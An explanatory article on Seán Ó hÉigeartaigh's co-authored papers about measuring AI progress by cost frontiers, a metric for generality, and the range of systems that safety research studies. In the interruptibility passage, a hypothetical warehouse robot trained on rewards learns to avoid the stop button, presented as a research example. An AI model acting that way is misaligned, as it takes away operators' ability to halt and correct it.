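# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's joint work on measuring AI progress and mapping AI safety research

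## The researcher, his co-authors and the questions they asked

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2018 and 2021 he co-wrote six papers on how to measure progress in AI and on which kinds of AI system safety researchers study. José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, computer scientists from the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, co-wrote all six. Shahar Avin, a colleague in Cambridge, co-wrote three. The group thought that people tracking progress relied too heavily on one number, the test score, and that safety researchers drew their lessons from too few kinds of AI system.

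### The people

Ó hÉigeartaigh came to the subject from biology, with a PhD in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin, according to his biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). From 2011 to 2014 he managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology. He then became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that researches global risks from new technologies and human activity. He set it up with its founders between 2013 and 2015, led its major research projects until 2020, and was its acting director from 2021 to 2023. All six papers date from years when he was leading those projects or was acting director.

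He also helped to create a second institution, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), in 2015 and 2016. It began as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to CFI's profile *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page lists him as Associate Director and as a Programme Director at CFI. His programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, is a joint venture of CFI and CSER, and his work there is mostly on the governance and geopolitics of the most advanced systems.

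Hernández-Orallo contributed expertise in AI evaluation, which means designing tests for machines and working out what the results are evidence of. In 2017 he published *The Measure of All Minds*, a book on how to evaluate natural and artificial intelligence together. Spanish grants paid for two research stays at CFI around that time. According to his home page, *José Hernández-Orallo*, his main post is now Director of Research at CFI, and he is on partial leave from a professorship in Valencia.

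Martínez-Plumed works in the same field. He and Hernández-Orallo had applied item response theory to machine-learning programs. This technique, which comes from the design of human exams, uses a single table of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. Martínez-Plumed was later also affiliated with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

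Avin's background is in risk. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists among his publications a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a 2019 chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the malicious-use report, as did Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A few months after that report, the four joined the two Valencians for the first of the six papers.

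Other specialists joined for particular papers. Bao Sheng Loe of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre and Lucy Cheke of the university's psychology department worked on a study that compared people, animals and machines. Jess Whittlestone, then a research fellow in Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme, joined for the 2020 paper on safety research. Outside their research papers, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh were also among the eight signatories of Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' preface to *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2021). The workshop was one of a yearly series on AI safety held at a large AI conference.

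### The project on paradigms of general intelligence

Part of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from AI. The project was called "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could adapt to many different situations, as people do, whereas most systems at the time did only one thing. A paradigm here is a way of conceiving or building AI.

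The Future of Life Institute's notice of the grant (2023) lists a recommended amount of $220,000 and a single primary investigator, Hernández-Orallo, with Cambridge as his university. The project's page at CSER in Cambridge, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, lists two principal investigators, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The funder probably recorded only the lead applicant, as funders often do. Acknowledgements in the group's papers from 2019 and 2021 list a single Future of Life Institute grant as supporting both men. John Burden, a computer scientist who was finishing a PhD at York, joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher in July 2020.

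The researchers began by contrasting a machine translation system, built for one task, with a household assistant meant to take on more and more daily chores. They asked whether the second kind of system carries more risk simply because it is more general, and broke this down into three research questions.

1. How should one define generality: by tasks, by goals, or by dominance, which the investigators connected with the ability to model other minds? And how does generality relate to capability, to computing resources and finally to risk?
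2. Which trade-offs are safe? A system might be very general but weak at everything, or strong within a narrow range.
3. Can "breadth growth" replace "performance explosion" as the picture of how AI advances? People who worry about AGI have often imagined one quantity, performance, shooting upwards. The investigators wondered whether a widening range of tasks would be a better thing to watch, and whether it would suggest safer routes to powerful systems.

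They planned to ask these questions about a long list of paradigms, including systems that learn from rewards, systems that copy demonstrations, "oracles" that only answer questions, and designs modelled on the brain. This was an ambitious plan for $220,000. Of the six papers, the 2021 one that introduced a metric for generality answers the first question most directly. It also touches on the second, suggesting that systems might be both general and safe if their resources, and therefore their capability, were limited.

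### Progress as a score over time

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A well-known early example is MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A program identifies the digit in each image, and its score is the percentage it gets wrong. This score measures the program's performance without accounting for the resources used to achieve it.

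In 2018 the usual way to report progress was to plot such scores against the date. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, pointed to two prominent examples, the AI Index and a tracking project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They worried that if a field rewards record scores, researchers will put too much effort into records and too little into systems that need less data or computing power, or that others can reuse. They used the MNIST chart as an illustration. After 2014 it has a cluster of results with more errors than people make, although earlier systems had already reached the human level. A reader who sees only error and date can't tell whether those later systems were pointless or needed far less computing power.

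They wanted to keep benchmarks and asked for more and better measurement. They cited DAWNBench, a 2017 competition that already took computing time into account alongside model quality, and an older literature on the costs of machine learning. But they found no single scheme that covered all the resources at once.

For this purpose they borrowed the idea of the Pareto frontier. As an invented example, suppose three programs read handwritten digits. Program A gets 1% wrong and draws 10 watts, B gets 2% wrong and draws 3 watts, and C gets 3% wrong and draws 5 watts. Nobody has a reason to choose C, because B makes fewer errors and uses less power. The choice between A and B depends on whether the buyer cares more about accuracy or power use. A and B form the Pareto frontier because, for each of them, no other program is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

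Now someone builds program D, which has a 2% error rate and runs on 1 watt. A chart of best scores over time doesn't change, because A still holds the record. But D replaces B on the frontier, and anyone with a small battery is better off. By the authors' standard, that is progress, at least where somebody wants that combination of accuracy and power use.

### Safety lessons from a few kinds of system

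The second assumption was about what safety researchers study. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, learns without being given the answers. It acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more reward. A standard example is a program that learns an Atari game by pressing buttons and tracking the score.

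Much safety work had used these two families of system. In an influential 2016 research agenda, Dario Amodei and colleagues concentrated on them and expected that "similar issues are likely to arise for other kinds of AI systems". In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues quoted that sentence as an assumption to examine. They reported a growing concern that safety research typically studied something narrower still, a reinforcement-learning agent that acts in discrete time steps, is trained before it is tested, and tries to maximise a given function.

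Interruptibility is one example of why the choice of system could matter. A system is interruptible if its operator can halt it while it is running. A warehouse robot might learn by reinforcement, earning a point for every parcel it shelves. It earns nothing while someone holds down the stop button, so if it goes on learning, it may come to avoid the part of the warehouse where the button is, though nobody intended this. A program that translates one sentence at a time keeps no running total of points, so the same problem hardly arises. A traffic-light controller may be easy to switch off, but the operator needs to know what the lights will do when it stops. Research on the robot will not answer that question, so "similar issues" seems to be a claim that someone should check.

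A fair defence of the narrower research is that people experiment on the systems they have. Krakovna (2018), in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, describes that approach as work on problems that are expected in advanced AI and can also be studied in current systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors conceded something similar in their survey when they wrote that landmark research "had to focus" on specific designs. Their evidence for the concern was thin in 2019: the quoted sentence and two online discussions, one of them Krakovna's. They did not gather data until the 2020 paper.

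The survey connects the two complaints. To count the costs of an AI system, the group had listed the resources it needs, such as data, hardware and human help. In the survey they used the same list to look for dangers, because anything a system depends on can fail. For example, a machine that needs a live GPS position may become unsafe if it loses the signal.

### The six papers

In order of date, with the question and the kind of evidence:

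- June 2018, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*. What does an advance cost, as well as how well does it score? Martínez-Plumed and colleagues built a formal framework and tried it on published game-playing systems.
- July 2018, Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*. What belongs to AI, and how has that changed? They counted topics in two decades of conference papers and about 50 years of documents from AITopics, an archive of AI news and research.
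- 2019, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. Which features of a system bear on its safety? Hernández-Orallo and colleagues classified features from existing literature and ran no experiments.
- 2020, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*. Does safety research cover the right kinds of AI? They used counts of AITopics documents.
- May 2021, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*. Who improves benchmark records, and how do others respond? They analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks.
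- November 2021, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Can one measure how general an individual is, separately from how capable? They applied new measures to test results from people, other animals and machines.

Hernández-Orallo's publication list also includes a 2022 conference paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Burden and others on how general-purpose a language model is.

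Martínez-Plumed is first author on three of the six papers and Hernández-Orallo on the other three. In computer science the first name usually belongs to whoever did most of the work, so it is reasonable to think that the two Valencians led the research, which also fits their expertise. Ó hÉigeartaigh's name comes last on the 2019 survey, the 2020 paper and the generality paper. Last place often goes to a senior colleague who advised or obtained funding, but it can equally go to the person who did least.

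The order of names may sometimes carry no information. On the cost paper, the four authors from outside Valencia appear alphabetically, which would explain why Ó hÉigeartaigh is last among them. The benchmark study first came out in September 2020 as Barredo, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks*, with all four authors in alphabetical order. In the journal version eight months later, Martínez-Plumed was first and Ó hÉigeartaigh had moved from fourth to third. Someone presumably reconsidered the credit, but the new order does not show who did what.

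A reader also can't tell which ideas came from which people. The cost paper ends by remarking that its method could be used to warn when a powerful capability becomes cheap enough for malicious actors. Four of its six authors had just worked on a report about that danger, so the remark may have come from them, but any of the six could have written it.

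## Counting what AI progress costs: a formal framework tried on published systems

In their June 2018 paper on the costs of AI, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues began with a list of the resources an AI system may need. It has eight entries, here with the kind of example they gave:

- data, such as the live traffic reports that a self-driving car uses
- knowledge, meaning rules and preferences that people supply, such as how bad it is for a spam filter to lose a genuine email
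- software, including the libraries a program depends on
- hardware, including sensors, motors and batteries
- manipulation, the authors' word for human help, such as recalibrating a robot
- computation
- network connections
- calendar time, which extra staff can't shorten. A digital assistant may need weeks of data to learn someone's habits.

The authors admitted that the boundaries are fuzzy. Labelled photographs are data, but people had to label them, so they could also count as human help. The authors saw no problem as long as every resource appears somewhere. Anyone adding up the costs has to be stricter, because counting the labelling twice would inflate the total.

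### From a list of resources to a value

The authors wrote ψ for performance and r for the amounts of all the resources. A utility function, U(ψ, r), combines them into one number, the value of the system to a particular receiver. "Receiver" is their word for whoever uses an advance, with their own budget and priorities. In the simplest case, benefits and costs separate:

U(ψ, r) = B(ψ) − Σᵢ Cᵢ(rᵢ)

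B(ψ) is the benefit that the performance brings, and each Cᵢ turns the amount of one resource into a cost. In an invented example, a clinic gains $500 a month from a program that transcribes doctors' notes. It pays $100 for computing and $150 for a secretary to correct mistakes, so the program is worth $250 a month. The separable form does not hold if benefits and costs interact. If the secretary checks every note anyway, extra accuracy is less valuable, so B depends on the human help as well as on ψ.

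The framework separates the system cost, C, incurred once to create a system, from the application cost, Cʲ, incurred in applying it for user or use number j. The total is C + ΣCʲ. In some early speech recognition systems, the paper's example, developers trained the system once, and then each of thousands of users spent hours customising their own copy. Later systems needed no customising, so the application cost fell.

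In an invented example, one program costs 10 to create and 2 per use, and another costs 100 to create and 0.5 per use. Both have cost 130 after 60 uses, and the second is cheaper from then on. After 1,000 uses, the first has cost 2,010 and the second 600. The more a system is used, the less its creation cost adds to the average cost per use, which is why the authors thought it worth spending more at the start on systems that others can adapt and reuse.

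A company's accounts can also leave out costs that it shifts to other people. When firms replaced telephone staff with recorded menus and voice recognition, they saved on wages, but customers lost time and became frustrated. The authors noted that even if this raised profits, it was not a Pareto improvement, because some people ended up worse off.

### The frontier and three kinds of progress

Receivers want different things, so there is often no single U to maximise. A large company may accept a big increase in computation for a modest gain that is useless to a student with a laptop. The authors therefore used the Pareto frontier instead, which does not depend on a single U.

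If one spam filter catches 60% of spam and another catches 80%, tossing a coin to choose between them for each email will catch about 70%. On a chart of accuracy alone, every point between the two filters can be reached by varying the odds. Now suppose the first filter took 10 days to train and the second took 20. Using both takes 30 days of training and catches less spam than the second filter alone. When training time is included, the frontier therefore runs in steps rather than in a straight line between the two filters.

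The authors counted three kinds of event as progress:

- A system moves the frontier for some known group of receivers. It may score higher, or reach the same score with less data, computation or human help. Extreme combinations that nobody wants don't count.
- A method falls slightly below the frontier but is more flexible. A user can reach many trade-offs by adjusting its settings, without having to combine several methods.
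- A method falls slightly below the frontier but is very different from the dominant one. If the dominant approach stalls, the different one may be what moves the frontier later.

The argument for diversity has some historical support. Neural networks were a minority approach to image recognition before one of them, AlexNet, won the field's main contest by a wide margin in 2012. But this criterion depends more on judgement than the other two, because almost any mediocre system is different in some respect, and the authors did not say how different a method must be to count or how far behind it may fall.

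### Go and Atari

The authors tried the framework on DeepMind's board-game programs. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the professional Go players they faced, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 straight online games against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games, and AlphaZero used a similar method for Go, chess and shogi.

DeepMind's papers reported the data and human help used for all five programs, but they reported computation in full for only two, Fan and Zero, and knowledge only in part for any of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors judged that hardware was relevant to all five programs but missing from the reports on each. Network and calendar time did not apply.

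That left three dimensions to plot. The authors measured performance by Elo rating, which estimates a player's strength from wins and losses, and human help by the Elo rating of the players a program had learned from. To compare computation on different chips, they treated one second-generation TPU, a chip Google designed for AI, as equal to 3 first-generation TPUs, 36 graphics processors (GPUs) or 180 ordinary processors (CPUs).

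AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the frontier. AlphaGo Fan dropped out because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and no human help. AlphaZero was not on the frontier either, although many people saw it as a breakthrough. The authors explained this by its generality, since the AlphaGo programs played one game and AlphaZero played three. Their cost formula partly captures this. The Go knowledge built into a program, such as which stones are open to capture, adds no cost for another game of Go, but someone has to replace it for chess. A chart that covers only Go doesn't show the work a more general program saves.

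The second case was a set of 20 systems, some with several variants, that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Full details of computation were available for only three. The authors roughly estimated the rest from the type of method or figures in later papers. They put three entries on the frontier of score and computation: variants of REACTOR, a fast learning agent from DeepMind; ES FF, a method that tries random changes and keeps what works; and Best Linear, a simple program from 2012.

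A 2022 revision of the paper, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, contains the underlying numbers, which don't fully support that list. Scores are scaled so that a human player gets 100.

| System | Training computation (CPU-days) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| ES FF | 0.04 | 40 |
| A3C, one-day version | 1 | 79 |
| REACTOR | 2 | 186 |
| REACTOR, longer training | 4 | 292 |
| Best Linear | 17 | 14 |
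| Rainbow | 40 | 232 |

Best Linear does worse than ES FF on both counts, but it learned from far fewer frames of play (0.15 million against a billion), so it would belong on a frontier that included data. A3C is on the frontier if the line runs in steps, but not if a straight line joins ES FF to REACTOR, because that line passes through a score of about 112 at one CPU-day. The authors allowed straight lines here because one method can train on half the games and another on the rest.

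More seriously, the computation column multiplies days by five for a GPU but doesn't account for how many processors ran at once. ES FF supposedly processed a billion frames in an hour on one CPU, about 280,000 a second, which is hard to believe, so the column seems to record elapsed time. REACTOR ran on at least ten CPUs, so its longer run used at least 40 CPU-days. It still has the best score, but its tenfold advantage over Rainbow in computation disappears.

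### What changed in 2022

The revision added new case studies and two resources, load and energy. Load is the size of the finished system, such as the number of adjustable values in a neural network, and energy is the power needed to build or run it.

One was ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It best supports the authors' thesis. After 2017, many new networks made more errors than the existing record-holder, so they look pointless on a chart of error against date. Several were built for phones and had far fewer adjustable values. When the authors also plotted size, operations and power, the MobileNet family of small networks was on the frontier next to much larger ones. They needed another group's measurements under controlled conditions for that plot, because the original papers measured computation in incompatible ways, some by training time and others by the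 number of operations per image.

The other main addition was voice assistants, but the authors could not draw a frontier for them. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google published none of the dimensions directly. The authors found an outside test of about 5,000 questions, in which Alexa attempted 20% in 2017 and over 50% a year later. They also found that a home device used less than a dollar of electricity a month, but found no figure for the companies' servers. They called for more effort, or regulation, so that users and governments could compare such systems. They discussed self-driving cars only briefly, suggesting disclosure rules like those for emissions.

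The list of Go programs stayed the same, but AlphaGo Master replaced AlphaGo Lee alongside AlphaGo Zero on the frontier, so the estimates must have changed. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee and had no human help, so AlphaGo Lee can only have been on the frontier in 2018 because the authors thought it needed less computation. In 2022 they wrote that AlphaGo Zero needed less.

A change in what the authors counted may explain the swap. In a footnote to the revision, they said they had left out the computation spent on self-play, the games a program plays against itself to produce training data, because some of DeepMind's papers did not report it clearly. The 2018 text has no such note. In a supplement, they added that self-play took most of the computation for Master, Zero and AlphaZero, so the revised chart omits most of the computation for three of its five programs. The chart shows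 how to apply the method, but it is poor evidence about which Go program was efficient.

### Missing data and too many dimensions

The authors expected researchers and reviewers to resist because extra indicators are a burden, and they conceded that missing data had made their own examples harder. But they argued that habits can change. They pointed out that researchers had neglected fairness a few years earlier and now had many technical measures of it, and that the costs of different kinds of error had become a normal part of evaluating machine learning. This answer is reasonable for academic papers but weaker for companies, which may have commercial reasons to keep costs secret. The authors seem to concede this by calling for regulation.

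Better data would expose another difficulty, because the more dimensions one counts, the easier it is for a system to be best on at least one of them. The table below extends the earlier invented example of programs that read handwritten digits.

| Program | Error | Power | Training images | Set-up time | Joins the frontier when one counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 W | 60,000 | 20 hours | error alone |
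| D | 2% | 1 W | 50,000 | 12 hours | power as well |
| C | 3% | 5 W | 10,000 | 15 hours | training images as well |
| B | 2% | 3 W | 50,000 | 5 hours | set-up time as well |

With all four columns, every program is on the frontier, so it no longer excludes any of them. Adding dimensions has a strong effect even when there are more systems. If 20 systems have random, unrelated values, on average about 4 are on the frontier with two dimensions, 7 with three, and 19 with nine (performance and all eight resources).

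Real costs tend to rise and fall together, which helps. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, compares scores with four measures of effort: dollars, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), elapsed time and number of turns. Three models were on all four frontiers and five were on none. But all four measures depend largely on how long a model works, and data and human help would probably be less closely linked. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors dealt with the number of dimensions by arguing that only some matter for a given technology, and that the receiver makes the final choice. So the frontier is most useful for a few costs someone cares about, and a full list of eight or ten works better as a checklist.

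### Cost reporting in 2025 and 2026

Prominent evaluations of AI agents now report cost next to score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and plotted accuracy against dollars and tokens. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% and cost about five times as much. A leaderboard that listed only scores would put GPT-5 first and omit the difference in price.

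The cost figures are still unreliable. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated that leaderboard's costs from its logs. One run with a published cost of $489.29 came out at $41.76, because of how the original figure had treated stored text that models reread at a discount. They also tested whether each step along the frontier, from one agent to the next more expensive one, brought a real gain in accuracy. For 27 of 35 steps, there was not enough data to tell. On a benchmark of software repairs, a $170.78 run beat a $34.16 run by 14.6 percentage points, a difference of only seven tasks out of 48. The computation figures in the 2018 paper were guesses based on incomplete papers, and eight years later the figures were still uncertain despite automatic logs.

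These leaderboards also include fewer costs than the 2018 paper recommended. Srinivasan and Menzies counted only what a user pays for tokens, not hosting, outside tools or human review. Token fees are one part of the application cost, and they include whatever the developer spent on data and training without showing it separately.

The 2018 paper was early and resembles the newer practice, but there is no clear evidence that it influenced it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) credits the idea of a cost–accuracy frontier to Kapoor and colleagues' earlier paper *AI Agents That Matter*. Srinivasan and Menzies link their approach to a long tradition in software engineering of weighing bugs found against the effort of finding them. Pareto frontiers are a standard tool in economics and engineering, so several groups could easily have adopted them independently.

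### Forecasts need a price

Researchers who study automation often ask whether a machine could do a task. In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors thought the answer might change completely depending on whether the forecaster meant "at a reasonable cost" or "full automation at whatever cost".

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes a newer measure, cost-of-pass, which is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. This can be compared with what a human expert charges. Suppose the expert charges $20 per task. If an AI attempt costs $2 and one in four succeeds, a correct answer costs $8 on average. If a harder task costs $5 an attempt and one in ten succeeds, a correct answer costs $50, so only the first task is worth automating, even though the AI can do both. In tests on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost-of-pass rose from the easiest to the hardest tier by 534%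 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 646% for OpenAI's o1.

The measure assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer for free and that failures do no harm. Models can rank differently where reliability matters. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by cost per successful attempt but second by cost per task it completed all 20 times. A forecast about customer refunds should probably use the latter measure.

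Prices also fall quickly, so a task that is too expensive to automate today may not stay that way. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that a 2024 system solved 53.6% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, at about $29 a puzzle. A later system reached 77.1% at about $2.56, and the paper's own system reached comparable accuracy for $0.25. The test conditions differed, so the exact ratio of more than a hundred to one is unreliable. But the drop is too large for test conditions alone to explain, and a forecaster who tracks only the best score would miss it.

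### Cheap capabilities and misuse

The group based the 2018 paper's closing remark about malicious actors on the shape of the frontier and had no real case to cite. By late 2026 there was a case that fits the remark fairly well.

In November 2026 officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes them as saying that attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost. Attackers were combining security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to commercial models. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the AI, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness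 within 90 minutes.

According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC also stressed that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This is close to what the 2018 authors had in mind. The models involved were often older ones with scores well below the record, so a chart of best scores would have given no warning. The change was in the resources needed to do something already possible.

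Open models, which anyone can download and run, can be very cheap to use. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction finance, reports that a full run costs $0.78 to $2.98 on open models. The same volume of text would cost $12 to $57 at the list prices of Anthropic's Claude models. That comparison doesn't show whether the cheap models are equally good at hacking. The NCSC also treats the attack software as important, and the framework would count that software as a separate resource.

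To give advance warning, someone would have to choose a dangerous capability, fix a level of skill, and track the cheapest system that reaches it. Neither version of the paper does this; the case studies are games, photographs and voice assistants. It would be harder than plotting Go programs, because attackers don't publish their costs.

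## What test scores and benchmark records show about generality and research communities

The cost framework needed figures that developers often did not publish, but for two papers in 2021 the group worked mainly with existing results. One paper uses test scores from people, animals and machines to measure how general each is. The other uses public benchmark results to study who sets the records.

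### Capability and generality

Suppose a test has 100 questions across ten levels of difficulty. Agent A solves every question up to level 5 and none above it. Agent B solves half the questions at every level. If 80 questions come from levels 1 to 5, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. If only 20 come from those levels, A scores 20% and B still scores 50%, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

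In the generality paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting success against difficulty. They wrote ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

If each level is a band one unit wide, A's curve is 1 high and 5 wide, and B's is 0.5 high and 10 wide. Both areas are 5, so A and B are equally capable.

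Generality depends on where the area lies. A fully general agent succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and at nothing beyond it, so its curve is a single step down. To measure how far a curve departs from a step, the authors weighted each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫₀^∞ h·ψ(h) dh

M divided by Ψ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. For a step, that average is exactly half of Ψ, which makes M equal to Ψ²/2. Any success further to the right makes M larger. The authors called the excess "spread", S, and defined generality, Γ, as its reciprocal:

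S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

The table adds agent C, which fails every easy task and solves every hard one.

| Agent | Solves | Ψ | M | S | Γ | Normalised generality, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to level 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| B | half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | everything above level 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column puts generality on a scale from −1 to +1, so that one can compare tests with different units of difficulty. Zero is the value for a flat curve like B's. (The published formula takes the square root of a negative number for any agent more general than B, so the authors presumably meant to take the root first and restore the sign afterwards.)

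B might be a specialist that knows half the subjects perfectly, or it might be right half the time by luck. The metric gives the same value in both cases. But it doesn't require anyone to sort the tasks into subjects beforehand, which is an advantage because the same agent can look broad or narrow depending on how the tasks are sorted.

A forecaster can use capability and generality to judge how high an agent's ability reaches and how broad it is. If the ten levels were the tasks in someone's job, agent A could do the easier half unsupervised. Agent B could do as much of the work, but a person would have to check all of it.

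### Results from people, animals and machines

The authors applied these measures to 13 combinations of test and difficulty scale. These are eight of them:

| Test | Who took it | What makes a task difficult | Mean γ | Correlation of γ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | complexity of the rule behind the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
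| Object recognition | people, macaques, 6 neural networks | distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | number of smells so far | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, neighbours | 419 classifiers | how many similar flowers are of another species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, tree depth | 419 classifiers | number of questions needed to identify the flower | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | how many systems do worse than the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
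| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | ranking of the orangutans' results | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The letter series is the clearest example of what the metric adds. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions were among the most capable test-takers but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fit a progression and failed easy ones that followed another pattern.

Most of the rats had nearly flat curves on the smell memory test. They made mistakes with few smells and still succeeded with many, so a single "memory capacity" describes them badly. Yet researchers often score this test by counting correct answers until the first mistake, which assumes that a rat remembers everything up to its limit and then fails.

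Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*. But *g* describes how strongly results correlate across a population and doesn't measure how general one person is. In the maze data, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general.

Spearman also proposed that *g* is weaker in more able groups. The authors applied this idea to individuals, asking whether generality falls as capability rises. If it did, the last column would be mostly negative, and it isn't. They took this as evidence against at least their version of the law. The very high value for object recognition is weak support because, as they acknowledged, the narrow range of difficulties may have produced it. One of the five results not shown above, for a 2015 computer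 chess championship, also looks wrong. The paper's summary gives it the same two values as the letter series and puts its mean generality below that of a 2005 championship, while a caption describes it as higher.

The authors offered a simple explanation for why general intelligence might evolve. If an animal has limited resources, and problems are equally common and equally rewarding, it does best by solving the easy ones first. An animal that does so is general in their sense. They also concluded that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but the evidence is mixed. People were more general in object recognition, but on another test simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

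Most of these tests also cover a narrow kind of task. Someone with a γ of 1 on the mazes is good at all sorts of easy mazes but may be hopeless at arithmetic. Drawing any conclusions about artificial general intelligence would require a much wider set of tasks on a common scale of difficulty.

### Generality, predictability and risk

A question in the paradigms project was whether a more general system is more dangerous. Once generality and capability are separate quantities, a system can be high on one and low on the other. For example, a household assistant that can do every simple chore but no difficult ones is general without being very capable.

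The authors noted that general agents are also easier to predict. A fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails every harder one, so testers who found that level would know which tasks it could do. If they saw agent C fail the easy tasks, they might wrongly conclude that it couldn't do the hard ones. The paper contains no data on accidents or harm, so the link to safety is an argument from the definitions.

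*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) develops the same concern. It came from researchers at several institutions, including the Valencian university and both Cambridge centres, CSER and CFI. In one example, six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's results depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while two others follow no simple pattern. Passengers can use the first two more safely because they know when not to travel. The researchers argued that developers should prioritise this kind of predictability over performance.

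The car that struggles in fog also shows that a system can be predictable without being general, as long as someone has found out what it is bad at.

### The choice of difficulty scale

The main objection to the generality metric is that it requires a definition of difficulty, and the choice of definition can change the result. This happened with the iris data, where the task is to identify the species of 150 flowers from four measurements. When the authors based difficulty on how many of a flower's ten most similar flowers belonged to another species, more capable classifiers tended to be less general. When they used the depth of a decision tree instead, the relationship became slightly positive, and the most capable classifier changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant, a much simpler method.

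The authors replied that the usual methods have a worse version of this problem. The results of item response theory depend on who takes the test. Adding a thousand copies of one odd program, which is easy with software, could make all the other test-takers look odd. Extra copies have no effect if difficulty is based on the task itself, such as the number of smells to remember.

This is a good answer where such a scale exists, but it doesn't help with a task like drafting a contract, which has no obvious unit of difficulty. In seven of the 13 analyses, the authors had to derive difficulty from the results of opponents, reference agents or other test-takers, so difficulty again depended on a group. A low γ can also mean either that the agent is a specialist or that the scale is a poor one, and the authors considered both explanations for the rats.

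A later paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem directly. It introduced a battery of test questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Cheke and Burden are among its authors, but Ó hÉigeartaigh is not.

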